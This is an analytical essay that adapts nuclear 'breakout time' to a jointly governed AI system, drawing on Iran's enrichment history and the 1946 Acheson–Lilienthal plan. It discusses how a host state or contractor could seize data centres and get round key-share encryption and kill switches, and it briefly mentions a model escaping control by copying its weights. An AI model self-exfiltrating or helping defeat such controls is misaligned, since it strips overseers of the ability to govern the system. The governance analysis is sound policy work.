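# Breakout time for a shared AI system: how long a holder would need to seize it and act decisively

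## What does breakout time measure in a shared AI system?

Breakout time is a measure from nuclear nonproliferation. Analysts applied it to Iran, where it meant the time the country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal tried to keep it at a year or more. A shared AI system is one whose important uses require the agreement of several governments or organisations, and its breakout time is how long a holder would need to seize it and act decisively. The founding agreement can give every member a vote and a piece of the decryption key, but the machines still sit in a particular country and run on its power grid, and that country's government commands the soldiers who could seize them.

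In a shared AI system, the holder is the member with physical possession of the machines, and the partners are the other members, who share authority over the system but don't possess the machines. Breakout time runs from the start of a seizure by the holder until the holder has a decisive advantage, a lead that the partners can no longer reverse by any means open to them. If that takes ten years, the partners have room to argue, bargain and rebuild, but if it takes a week, their votes give them very little protection once the holder decides to ignore them.

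### The machines, the weights and the locks

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who can read the weights can run the model or alter it, including by training away rules its makers built in. Ordinary users can't read them. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, describes how a request to a leading commercial model goes to a server that OpenAI or Anthropic controls, and only the output comes back. A partner in a shared system could similarly use a model every day without having a copy of it.

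Weights do nothing until chips run them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risk, measures computing capacity in Nvidia H100s, which are chips built for AI work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and the treaty would cover any cluster equal to 16 of them. A data centre houses large numbers of such chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses "compute" to mean the chips, the data centres and the electricity together. A holder that seizes a data centre but loses the substation supplying it cannot run the chips.

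Two kinds of lock can keep the holder from using the system freely. The first is encryption, which makes the weights unreadable without a key. The members can divide that key into key shares, a set number of which must be combined before anyone can read the weights. One standard method, Shamir's Secret Sharing, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while a line through a single point can have any slope. The key is the value where the line crosses an axis, and each member gets a different point on the line. Any two members can then recover the key, but one alone learns nothing about it. Curves of higher degree require more points, so a group that wants to require six members can use a fifth-degree curve.

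The second lock is a kill switch, which lets someone away from the site disable the machines. Key shares keep the weights from the holder but leave it with working chips. A kill switch disables those chips, but it does nothing about a copy of the weights that has already left the building. Both locks are within the holder's physical reach, so they only give the partners more time, and how much depends on engineering details that vary by design.

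### The Intelsat for AGI proposal

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a shared system in enough detail to apply these ideas to it. MacAskill wrote the note for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do, at lower cost.

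The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because of their place in the chip supply chain. A simple majority settles most questions, and the United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide those questions without seizing anything. But deploying a model or releasing its weights would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. A seizure would let the United States make those decisions without the other founders.

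Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and distribute the parts among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. MacAskill proposes both safeguards in case the United States defects, for example by taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

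A two-thirds threshold among nine founders requires six parts, so a defecting United States would need five besides its own. The other eight founders could reach six without it, and in principle they could keep running the system on the half of the machines outside American territory. They would be much better off than if every chip were in one country. But the United States could also use any switches open to all founders, and it might use them on the partners' half first.

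In the footnotes to the newsletter edition of the note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill is more open about the difficulties and concedes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept the kill switches. He offers a milder variant, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States defected under this variant, it would keep every chip it owns and could lose only the partners' chips housed in American buildings.

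MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications. He says he doesn't currently plan to pursue this line of research and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He has also grown more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. The note is useful here because he names the likely holder and designed the locks with that holder in mind.

### From seizure to decisive advantage

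A breakout begins when the holder takes the site. Once the holder has sole custody, the shared AI system is a captive system, though at first nobody may be able to use it. The holder then has to get usable weights and run them free of the shared controls, and the time this takes is the bypass time. Finally, the holder has to turn the freely running system into an advantage that the partners cannot undo.

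Warning time is the part of breakout time that remains when the partners detect the attempt. Response time is how long they need, after detection, to decide on a countermeasure and make it work. The timeline below shows how these periods relate to the holder's actions. All its durations are invented for illustration.

| Day | Holder | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Prepares in secret | See nothing |
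| 0 to 2 | Takes the site | Do not yet know |
| 2 to 62 | Works to obtain usable weights | Detect the attempt on day 10, with 170 days of warning time left |
| 62 to 70 | Restores operation without the shared controls, which ends a bypass time of 68 days | Prepare a countermeasure |
| 70 to 180 | Uses the captive system to build a decisive advantage | Complete the countermeasure on day 130, if their response time is 120 days |

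Breakout time in this example is 180 days, and the partners succeed with 50 days to spare. If they had needed 200 days to respond, their countermeasure would have come on day 210, 30 days too late, even though they noticed the seizure on day 10.

Gan considers a similar case, in which two rival countries agree to pause AI development and the one that is behind secretly continues. If the pause still has long enough to run, the leader keeps its lead only if the delay before detection, plus the delay before its response takes effect, is shorter than the time the rival needs to catch up. For a shared system, breakout time replaces catch-up time. Let B be breakout time, D the days from the start of the seizure to its detection, and L the response time. The partners are in time if D + L < B, which means L must be less than the warning time, B − D. A long breakout time is therefore not enough by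 itself. A 2026 article on verifying AI agreements in War on the Rocks, a publication on security affairs, also discusses whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. It calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic", which seems right, because the same subtraction applies to AI even though most of the physics of uranium does not.

Secret preparation is work that the holder does before day 0 without the partners' knowledge. It doesn't count toward breakout time, but it can shorten it a great deal. Suppose the holder's engineers secretly spend a year rehearsing how to get at the weights, and so cut the 60 days in the example to 5. Breakout time drops to 125 days. The partners still detect the seizure on day 10 and still take 120 days to respond, so they finish on day 130, five days too late.

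A holder that prepares in advance can also benefit from the time its partners need to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements in which the chips enforce the rules. A country that has secretly learned to bypass the restrictions gains time after its rival finds out, because the rival may need longer to disable the restrictions on its own chips. Partners who respond to a seizure by running the shared system themselves would face a similar delay, because they would have to assemble their key shares and clear any other controls they had agreed to.

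The last stage is the hardest to define because it depends on what counts as decisive. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, define a "decisive strategic advantage" as superiority that would let one actor achieve world domination, with nobody able to challenge it effectively. A holder may need much less, since it only has to get beyond the reach of its partners, who could be a few allies with small armies.

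An estimate of breakout time can't be checked unless it states its end point, and the choice of end point can change the answer completely. In the illustrative calibration of Gan's model, a country six months behind breaks the pause at its start and overtakes the frozen leader after 12 months. Yet if the leader stays paused for the full 36 months and then restarts, it still reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in month 39.6, before its rival does. Breakout therefore took a year if overtaking is decisive, but it never succeeded if the end point is reaching that level of AI first. Gan chooses overtaking and acknowledges that this is an assumption, which fits a world where even a temporary lead has value.

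Breakout time also depends on when it is measured. In the same model, catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year of full compliance and 5.74 months after two, because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months while capabilities stay frozen. Partners in a shared system who let the holder keep adding chips in its own territory should expect breakout time to shorten too.

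### Who the holder might be

The obvious holder is the host state, acting through its government. That is the case MacAskill worries about.

A faction inside the state could also seize the site. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project under sole US government control and lists internal power grabs among the crises for which it should have a detailed response plan. The rest of the faction's own government may be as alarmed as the partners, and it has police and troops within driving distance. But the partners might lose days working out whether the seizure is a coup or national policy, and they would probably respond differently to each.

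The third candidate is the company that runs the site. MacAskill would contract out development to one or more companies, and mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their engineers would know the system better than any soldier, so they would presumably need less time to get it running again. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* ranks a private company as less likely than a government project or an international consortium to end up as a de facto world government, because the company's own state starts with far more hard power and can monitor what it does.

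That power can also work in the holder's favour. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, under which the US executive can compel companies to accept contracts for the national defence, though how far this power extends in practice is contested. A host state might therefore begin a breakout without soldiers, by sending the contractor a confidential order. The partners could then fail to notice day 0 when it happened and have trouble dating it even afterwards.

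### Other meanings of "breakout"

The closest published measure concerns agreements to limit or pause AI. Barnett and Scher define breakout time as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities, probably in violation of an agreement. *AI breakout time* borrows the idea from the Iran nuclear deal and argues for a pause that keeps everyone at least two to three years away from dangerous capabilities. A country that breaks a pause has to build something that doesn't exist yet, whereas the holder of a shared system already houses the finished system and has to unlock it. This removes the development stage and makes the locks matter far more.

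"Breakout" can also mean an AI system escaping its own confinement. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control by copying its weights off the developer's hardware. Breakout by a holder instead means that people seize the model.

Cybersecurity firms also use the term "breakout time", but for a much shorter process. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) defines it as the time between an intruder's first access to a network and its move onto another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. These figures don't measure how long a government would need to turn a seized AI system into a decisive advantage.

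## How was breakout time calculated for Iran, and how well did it serve?

Analysts could calculate Iran's breakout time from a few physical quantities, most of which inspectors could check. Governments could therefore bargain over the number, but the estimate also depended on the inspectors.

### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Iran uses gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift outwards. Each centrifuge separates very little, so engineers connect many in cascades. A cascade produces enriched uranium and a depleted waste stream called tails. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons use about 90%. The same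 centrifuges can make both, as Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* explains, so a civilian enrichment plant already has the equipment for a breakout.

The standard measure of the effort is the separative work unit (SWU). Suppose that F kilograms of starting material, with a share f of uranium-235, yield P kilograms of product with share p and W kilograms of tails with share w. The separative work in SWU is then

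P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material gets closer to being pure in either one. The formula therefore measures how much more separated the isotopes are when the uranium leaves the plant than when it went in. Each IR-1, Iran's oldest centrifuge model, does roughly 1 SWU a year.

The target is one significant quantity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, sets this at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

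Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, worked through an example in March 2021 using a spreadsheet by Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first hydrogen weapon test. Henderson assumed cascades with a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year, fed with uranium already enriched to 19.75%, and tails of 0.4%. Each kilogram of 90% product then takes 17.70 SWU, so the cascades could make about 338 kg a year, containing 305 kg of uranium-235. That is about 12 significant quantities, so the first would take one month. Henderson also assumed that the machines run perfectly, which he considered unlikely even without sabotage.

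The result depends heavily on the starting material. The table below keeps Henderson's 6,000 SWU and 0.4% tails and varies only that material. The first three figures for work per kilogram are his, and the formula above reproduces them. The other figures come from the same formula.

| Starting material | Work per kg of 90% product | Starting uranium for one bomb | Time for one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
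| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 170.42 SWU | 8,000 kg | 9.5 months |
| 3.67% | 63.29 SWU | 760 kg | 3.5 months |
| 19.75% | 17.70 SWU | 130 kg | 1 month |
| 60% | 4.39 SWU | 42 kg | 1 week |

Uranium enriched to 20% is most of the way to 90%, as counting atoms shows. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses to the tails, the centrifuges have to remove about 810 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 3.67%, about 155 more to reach 20%, and only another 27 to reach 90%.

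To take this short cut, a country needs enough partly enriched uranium, which for one bomb is about 760 kg enriched to 3.67%. A country with less has to start partly from natural uranium, so a limit on the stock can lengthen breakout time even if every centrifuge keeps running. In these terms, a fully trained AI system resembles a very large and highly enriched stock.

### How the 2015 deal reached a year

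Iran's breakout time was two to three months before it accepted an interim deal in November 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* reported an outside estimate as low as 1.0 to 1.6 months if Iran used its whole stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20%.

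*Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a 2015 Washington Institute paper by Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, showed how much the estimate depended on its inputs. Heinonen estimated that the 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges then running would need six to seven months if they started from natural uranium, or three months if they started from Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 3.5%. If Iran also switched on its other 9,000 or so IR-1s, those times would fall to about three months and four to six weeks, respectively.

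Iran reached the final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For ten years, it limited Iran to 6,104 installed centrifuges, all IR-1s, down from about 19,000, and allowed only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. For 15 years, Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms. The deal also blocked the plutonium route to a bomb by requiring Iran to redesign its unfinished reactor at Arak.

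At 1 SWU a year each, 5,060 centrifuges would need about 11 months to make one significant quantity from natural uranium. The permitted 300 kg of gas contains about 200 kg of uranium, roughly a quarter of what one bomb requires at that enrichment level. Using it would cut the time to a little over nine months. The US government nevertheless claimed at least a year, so its modellers presumably allowed for delays and losses that this simple calculation omits. The Arms Control Association lists the likely ones as the time to reconfigure the cascades, breakages, and uranium lost in processing.

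Outsiders couldn't check those allowances. At a briefing in March 2015, a US official said that the six powers had not shared their models with one another but had all reached "remarkably similar results" (Iran Watch, *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks (Excerpts)*, 2015). This is fairly reassuring, since Russia and China had no obvious reason to support the American figure. But published estimates agreed less well. Heinonen estimated seven to eight months for 6,500 centrifuges and 500 kg of low-enriched gas, while the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that tracks nuclear programmes, estimated a year for 6,000 centrifuges and the same stock.

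### Why negotiators chose a year

*What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces the one-year benchmark to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, until recently the White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. He thought a year's notice would give the United States more than enough time to destroy the facility. By October 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry was describing a year as the goal of the talks, though he spoke only of an "opportunity to respond". The usual explanation was that a year would allow time to detect a violation, try sanctions, and use force if they failed.

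Chin and Lincy doubt the middle step because new sanctions would take more than a year to work. In their view, the one-year standard always depended on a threat to bomb, whether or not its supporters acknowledged this. If they are right, the time needed depended mainly on how quickly the United States could decide to attack.

PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), a hostile opinion column, quotes a reporter asking a US official why the negotiators had picked a year and not nine or 15 months. The official replied that the decision was so old that they would have to go back and check, then cited complicated classified calculations. The column's treatment of this exchange is partly fair, because negotiators can use enrichment models to work out which limits produce a one-year breakout time but not whether a year is enough.

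To show that, officials would also have had to estimate detection time plus response time, as Heinonen tried to do. If Iran made no effort to hide a violation, he expected the IAEA to detect it within two weeks at worst, and its board to need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran concealed its work, environmental samples would take at least two months to analyse, and a second round would probably take another month. He thought this would leave only three or four months to act, presumably counting from his own shorter estimate of breakout time rather than a full year.

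Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, add the time needed for political decisions. Technical staff first have to reach a judgement, then their leaders have to accept it and persuade other countries. Nobody had a unit like the SWU for measuring these steps, although they could take as much of the year as detection did. The partners in a shared AI system would have to allow for similar delays.

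### What the estimate left out

Hardly anyone believed that Iran would start a breakout to get one bomb. Richard Nephew, formerly the lead sanctions expert on the US negotiating team, conceded this in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, written during the talks. A state with a single crude device invites attack and cannot strike back afterwards. In a detailed criticism published in February 2015, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a Philadelphia think tank, argued that Iran would want to test a bomb and have at least one more in reserve, and that even three bombs' worth of uranium would be a gamble, since North Korea's first two tests had failed. FPRI therefore distinguished "nominal" breakout time, for one bomb's worth, from "effective" breakout time, for enough uranium to be reasonably sure of a usable weapon.

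Both sides thus agreed that a real breakout would take longer than the official number, but they drew opposite conclusions. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out that making more material would take longer and give inspectors a better chance of noticing. FPRI complained that the White House had let the public think Iran was eight weeks from a weapon, which made almost any deal look good. Basing the estimate on material for one bomb is a sensible precaution for raising the alarm in time, but it exaggerates the danger when used to show how badly a country needs a deal.

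Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, raised the opposite concern, that a bomb might need less than 25 kg. Nephew replied that a country risking so much on its first bomb would choose a design it could be sure of. The 25 kg figure also allows for some waste in manufacture.

The calculation also left out the time needed to build a weapon. After enrichment, Iran would have to turn the uranium gas into metal, cast and machine a core, surround it with explosives and probably fit the weapon to a missile. When the negotiations ended, US intelligence agencies thought this would take a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). They assumed that Iran could do this work while it was enriching, so the whole project would still take about a year. Later estimates ranged from General Mark Milley's "several months" in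 2023 to two years in an Israeli assessment leaked in 2020.

Negotiators still had a good reason to end the breakout count at the uranium. Once Iran had the material, it could finish the weapon at smaller sites that are harder to detect or bomb, according to The Iran Primer. Enrichment was the last stage at which other countries could reliably find and stop the work. Ending the count for a shared AI system at a decisive advantage follows the same reasoning.

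A more serious gap was that the official estimate covered only the facilities Iran had declared, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use covert ones. Iran had already built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow and disclosed it only after foreign intelligence services had found it. Supporters of the deal replied that the JCPOA gave inspectors a right to visit undeclared sites, and that a country relying only on secret plants would need much longer without its main machines and stock. The second reply is weaker against a mixed strategy that Heinonen described, in which Iran makes low-enriched uranium openly and finishes enriching it at a small hidden plant. By the table above, more than 60% of the work is already done when uranium reaches 3.67%.

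Even the performance of the declared centrifuges was disputed. The United States assumed that an IR-1 produced 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, while Iran used 0.66. But in August 2014 the head of Iran's atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, claimed that the machines yielded a little under 2 SWU. Heinonen and Henderson thought his figure was based on kilograms of gas, which converts to about 1.3 SWU based on kilograms of uranium. At that rate, the proposed limits would give a breakout time of seven or eight months. Nephew answered that Iran had been trying for years to build up a large stock and had little reason to run its machines below capacity, so their average output over eight years was a better guide. His argument seems more convincing because it doesn't depend on interpreting an official's remark. Still, the dispute shows that one uncertain input could cut the one-year estimate by a third.

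### Nephew against the seven problems

FPRI lists seven problems. The first is that nominal breakout time differs from effective breakout time. The others are that Iran might reconnect its idle centrifuges, that nobody knew how many it had, that it could exceed a cap on its stock, that it could reverse a cap on centrifuge output, that the calculation was based on the wrong plant, and that more time isn't necessarily better.

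FPRI wanted Iran to dismantle its idle surplus centrifuges, because North Korea had reversed many similar "disablement" measures faster than experts expected. The Institute for Science and International Security hadn't found a method of disabling centrifuges that would take more than six months to undo. Nephew based his estimate on Iran's past installation rate instead. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 the following year. Installing 13,000 stored machines at that rate would take over two years, and he expected inspectors to notice almost at once if Iran tried to go faster.

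He also thought that destroying the spares would backfire, because Iran would then demand a factory to replace worn-out machines, and a legitimate factory would make it much harder to recognise parts meant for a secret plant. Destroying the spares would therefore lengthen the estimated breakout time at the declared sites but make a covert site harder to find.

FPRI feared that Iran would keep uranium in its stock that it was supposed to ship out or convert, perhaps by pretending that a conversion plant had broken down. Nephew replied that the planned 300 kg limit covered uranium in every form, including both oxide and gas. Iran therefore couldn't evade the limit by converting the gas to oxide and later back again. It could still exceed the limit slowly and blame technical trouble, which Heinonen called "creep-out", and the deal relied on someone being willing to object to such a small violation.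 FPRI's objection to reversible caps on centrifuge output mattered less because the final deal limited the number and type of centrifuges.

FPRI had a stronger case about location. It argued that air strikes would probably stop a breakout at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, so Iran would use Fordow, which was deep enough to survive Israeli and perhaps even American bombs. Once the centrifuges were running there, the length of the breakout would matter less. Events only partly supported this argument. The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and Fordow was among the sites the United States hit. But much of the enriched uranium is probably in tunnels that American munitions can't reach, so FPRI was right to consider location as well as time.

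Its last objection is to the purpose of the measure. The United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb the enrichment plants, and FPRI doubted that diplomacy would succeed in the middle of a breakout. It suggested that a shorter time might deter Iran better, because Iran would know that the only possible response was an immediate attack. Nephew doesn't address this argument. It is risky because a government with only weeks to decide has to act on whatever evidence it has, including a false alarm.

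FPRI's conclusion that the one-year figure "doesn't mean anything" is too strong. Four of the seven problems it lists are ways Iran could shorten or evade the year, and they would hardly matter if the year had no value. Nephew makes a more modest case for the measure. In a second article after the deal was signed, Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off*, he accepts that reasonable people could doubt whether breakout was a realistic risk, and compares a year under the deal with two or three months without it. An imperfect measure is good enough for that comparison if its errors affect both estimates about equally.

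### The number as a target

Once the six powers had adopted a breakout time of one year, it shaped the rest of the bargaining. The official at the March 2015 briefing called breakout time "our fundamental redline" and said that a concession in one part of a proposal had to be offset elsewhere. Defense One compares the inputs to sliders, since Iran has to run fewer centrifuges if it keeps more uranium. The number was useful to negotiators because it let them compare very different packages on one scale.

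But the scale also had political uses. FPRI quotes Samore as saying that the administration needed a one-year figure to sell the deal to Congress and allies. Negotiators could trade one quantity in the calculation, such as centrifuges, for another, such as kilograms of enriched uranium. Inspection rights and limits on research mattered just as much in the long run but added nothing to the official figure at the start. The JCPOA included both, so the negotiators did consider more than breakout time, but public debate in Washington often focused on the figure alone.

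The Arms Control Association also notes that breakout time measures what a country can do, not what it intends to do. A falling estimate can make a decision to build a bomb look inevitable, and a government may cite it to justify a strike. Iran's estimate fell sharply after 2019 with no public sign that its leaders had decided to build a weapon. The association suggested combining technical limits with efforts to influence that decision.

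### From 2018 to 2026

The United States withdrew from the JCPOA in May 2018. In 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in steps it announced in advance, apparently to press the other parties for sanctions relief. By June 2020 it held 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to 2 to 4.5%, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen from 12 months to between three and six months.

In April 2021 Iran started enriching to 60%. This mattered because, as the table above shows, a plant that needs a month starting from 19.75% needs about a week starting from 60%. In March 2022 a State Department official put Iran's breakout time at "as little as one week". A year later Milley told Congress it was 10 to 15 days, according to an older edition of the Congressional Research Service's briefing hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably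 less than one week".

Breakout time didn't include the work of building a weapon. This omission mattered little when enrichment took a year, because Iran could do both jobs at once. Once enrichment time had fallen to a week, building the weapon made up almost all of the time to a bomb, and inspectors would find that work hard to see.

State Department officials also said that a return to the deal would lengthen breakout time, but not back to a full year, because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* likewise notes that Iran could ship out uranium and take machines apart, but its engineers would keep what they had learned. The designers of any agreement that relies on breakout time have to expect such permanent losses. A holder's engineers might similarly learn a great deal about a shared AI system during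 ordinary operation, long before any secret preparation begins.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. American intelligence had said publicly that year that Iran was not building a weapon. Negotiators had once planned for governments to detect a dash for the bomb and then decide what to do. Whatever the attackers' reasons, a breakout time of under a week had left almost no time for this.

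In September 2025 the UN reimposed sanctions at the request of European powers, and in October Iran declared the deal over, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026. *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, a Reuters report published by Ynet in May, gives the latest public intelligence estimates. Before June 2025, US agencies thought Iran could enrich the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, and the second war did not change that estimate.

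These figures are for building a complete bomb, but Israel National News' *US report* presented the nine months to a year as Iran's "breakout time". A reader who compared that with the "less than one week" of May 2025 would conclude that the bombing had lengthened breakout time about fiftyfold. The like-for-like increase was much smaller, from 3–6 months to 9–12 months.

### An estimate without inspectors

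Until June 2025, IAEA staff inspected Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They supplied the inputs for calculating breakout time: how much uranium there was, how enriched it was, and which centrifuges were running. Since then they have had no access to the bombed sites. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, or of another 8,599.6 kg at lower levels. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the 2025 war, or whether it contains nuclear material. On 18 November, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board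 that Iran had still provided no information about its declared material, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

Analysts can still calculate breakout time, but the result now varies widely with what they assume about Iran's uranium and centrifuges. By the formula above, making one bomb's worth from 60% uranium takes about 122 SWU. If Iran can't reach its stock or has no working centrifuges, it can't break out at all for now. With 100 advanced centrifuges in an unknown building, each producing 5 SWU a year, it would need about three months. With 1,000, it would need nine days. US and Iranian officials have said that enrichment has not resumed, and Iran's foreign minister says the uranium is under rubble, but inspectors can't confirm either statement.

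When inspectors lose access, they also take longer to detect a breakout, so warning time may shrink even if breakout time stays the same. A holder that seized a shared AI system would probably expel the partners' staff on the first day, which would make the partners' estimate less reliable in the same way.

If inspectors returned, they wouldn't be able to fix this quickly. They would be looking for material that nobody has been able to track since June 2025, at sites damaged by two wars. If they found less than 440.9 kg, they would have to work out whether the rest was under the rubble or at another site. Until they knew, they would have no reliable stock figure for the calculation.

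## What earlier estimates exist for seizing a jointly owned or remotely locked asset?

The holder of a shared AI system would have the machines without full authority to use them. Two earlier nuclear cases resemble that position more closely than Iran's does, because Iran owned its centrifuges and could start a breakout without anyone's consent. A 1946 American plan would have put internationally owned atomic plants in countries strong enough to seize them. After 1991, Ukraine had thousands of Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil while the launch codes stayed in Moscow. In both cases, people estimated how long the host country would need to gain full use of the plants or weapons.

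### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

The State Department published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote it for a committee chaired by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson. The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the uranium, the plants that turned it into bomb material, and the stockpiles. Nations and companies could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive materials.

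The board assumed that the Authority couldn't defend its property, because a UN guard would be little more than a token against the army of the surrounding country. The board relied instead on the Authority's charter to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a country that seized those on its territory would face others with similar plants on theirs.

International ownership would also make a seizure easy to recognise. Inspectors at a national enrichment plant have to work out what the owner is doing with it, but no country would have any right to run one of the Authority's plants, so taking one over would be a violation in itself. The board called this an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal", meaning that detection would take almost no time.

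The board thought the country would need a year or more after a seizure to produce enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. This end point is much later than the one used for Iran and closer to a decisive advantage. The board showed no calculation, and it assumed that the Authority would keep its stocks small and in a form that was hard to use in bombs.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says the other countries would use that year to take over the plants on their own territory and prepare for atomic war. A country that did this promptly would have its first weapons at about the same time as the country that started the race, but it wouldn't have stopped the breakout. A country without a plant would have to rely on an ally that had one.

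The balance would not exist at the start either, because all the working plants were in the United States. The board admitted that other nations' only security was American goodwill or secret programmes of their own. It also assured American readers that their country would be in "a favorable position" if the plan collapsed during the transition. A shared AI system that began in one member's data centres would have the same weakness until the other members were running comparable machines.

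### Denaturing and the estimate of one to three years

The board's other safeguard was denaturing, which means mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element. Ordinary chemistry can't separate the two isotopes because they react alike. For uranium-235 the obvious choice is uranium-238, which makes denaturing the reverse of enrichment. The mixture still works as reactor fuel. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed letting nations run power reactors on denatured fuel with only light supervision. To turn that fuel into weapons, a country would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive waste products, remove the denaturant and build weapons plants. The board thought this might take two or three years and yield a small number of weapons.

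The technical details were secret, so the public had trouble judging how much safety denaturing provided. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, called together some of its leading scientists to settle the matter. Twelve of them, including Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg, signed a statement that the State Department (1946) released on 9 April. They estimated that building the separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take "not less than one nor more than three years". If a country already had the plants, it would still need "some months".

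The second figure matters more for breakout because a country could secretly build a separation plant before seizing anything, which would cut the delay from years to months. The scientists warned against relying on denaturing for even one year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, so their estimate depended on inspection as well as physics. They also rejected the idea that denaturing alone could make a system of control safe.

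Denaturing turned out to work less well for plutonium than the board had hoped. The natural denaturant is plutonium-240, which builds up in reactor fuel as the fuel is used. It emits neutrons spontaneously, and these can start the chain reaction before the bomb's core is fully compressed, which weakens the explosion. But in 1977 the US government disclosed that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. It has never published the exact mix of isotopes, and some specialists suspect the plutonium was purer than what ordinary power stations produce. Still, the US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that even a simple design using reactor-grade plutonium would reliably yield one or a few kilotons, and that advanced nuclear states could do much better.

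A country with such plutonium can therefore skip the separation plant and the one to three years for removing the denaturant, though it still has to extract the plutonium from the fuel and build the weapon. The scientists of 1946 had partly allowed for this, since they wrote that in some cases denaturing would only make a weapon much less effective. The board was more confident in denaturing and called better methods of using denatured material "dubious", but it accepted that progress might change this and wanted the Authority to keep reviewing the line between safe and dangerous.

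Denaturing works better for uranium, because nobody can make a practical bomb from uranium that is mostly uranium-238. But the scientists assumed that a country would need plants like the huge wartime works at Oak Ridge to enrich it. Gas centrifuges have since made enrichment much easier, as the one-month estimate for Iran's 20% uranium shows.

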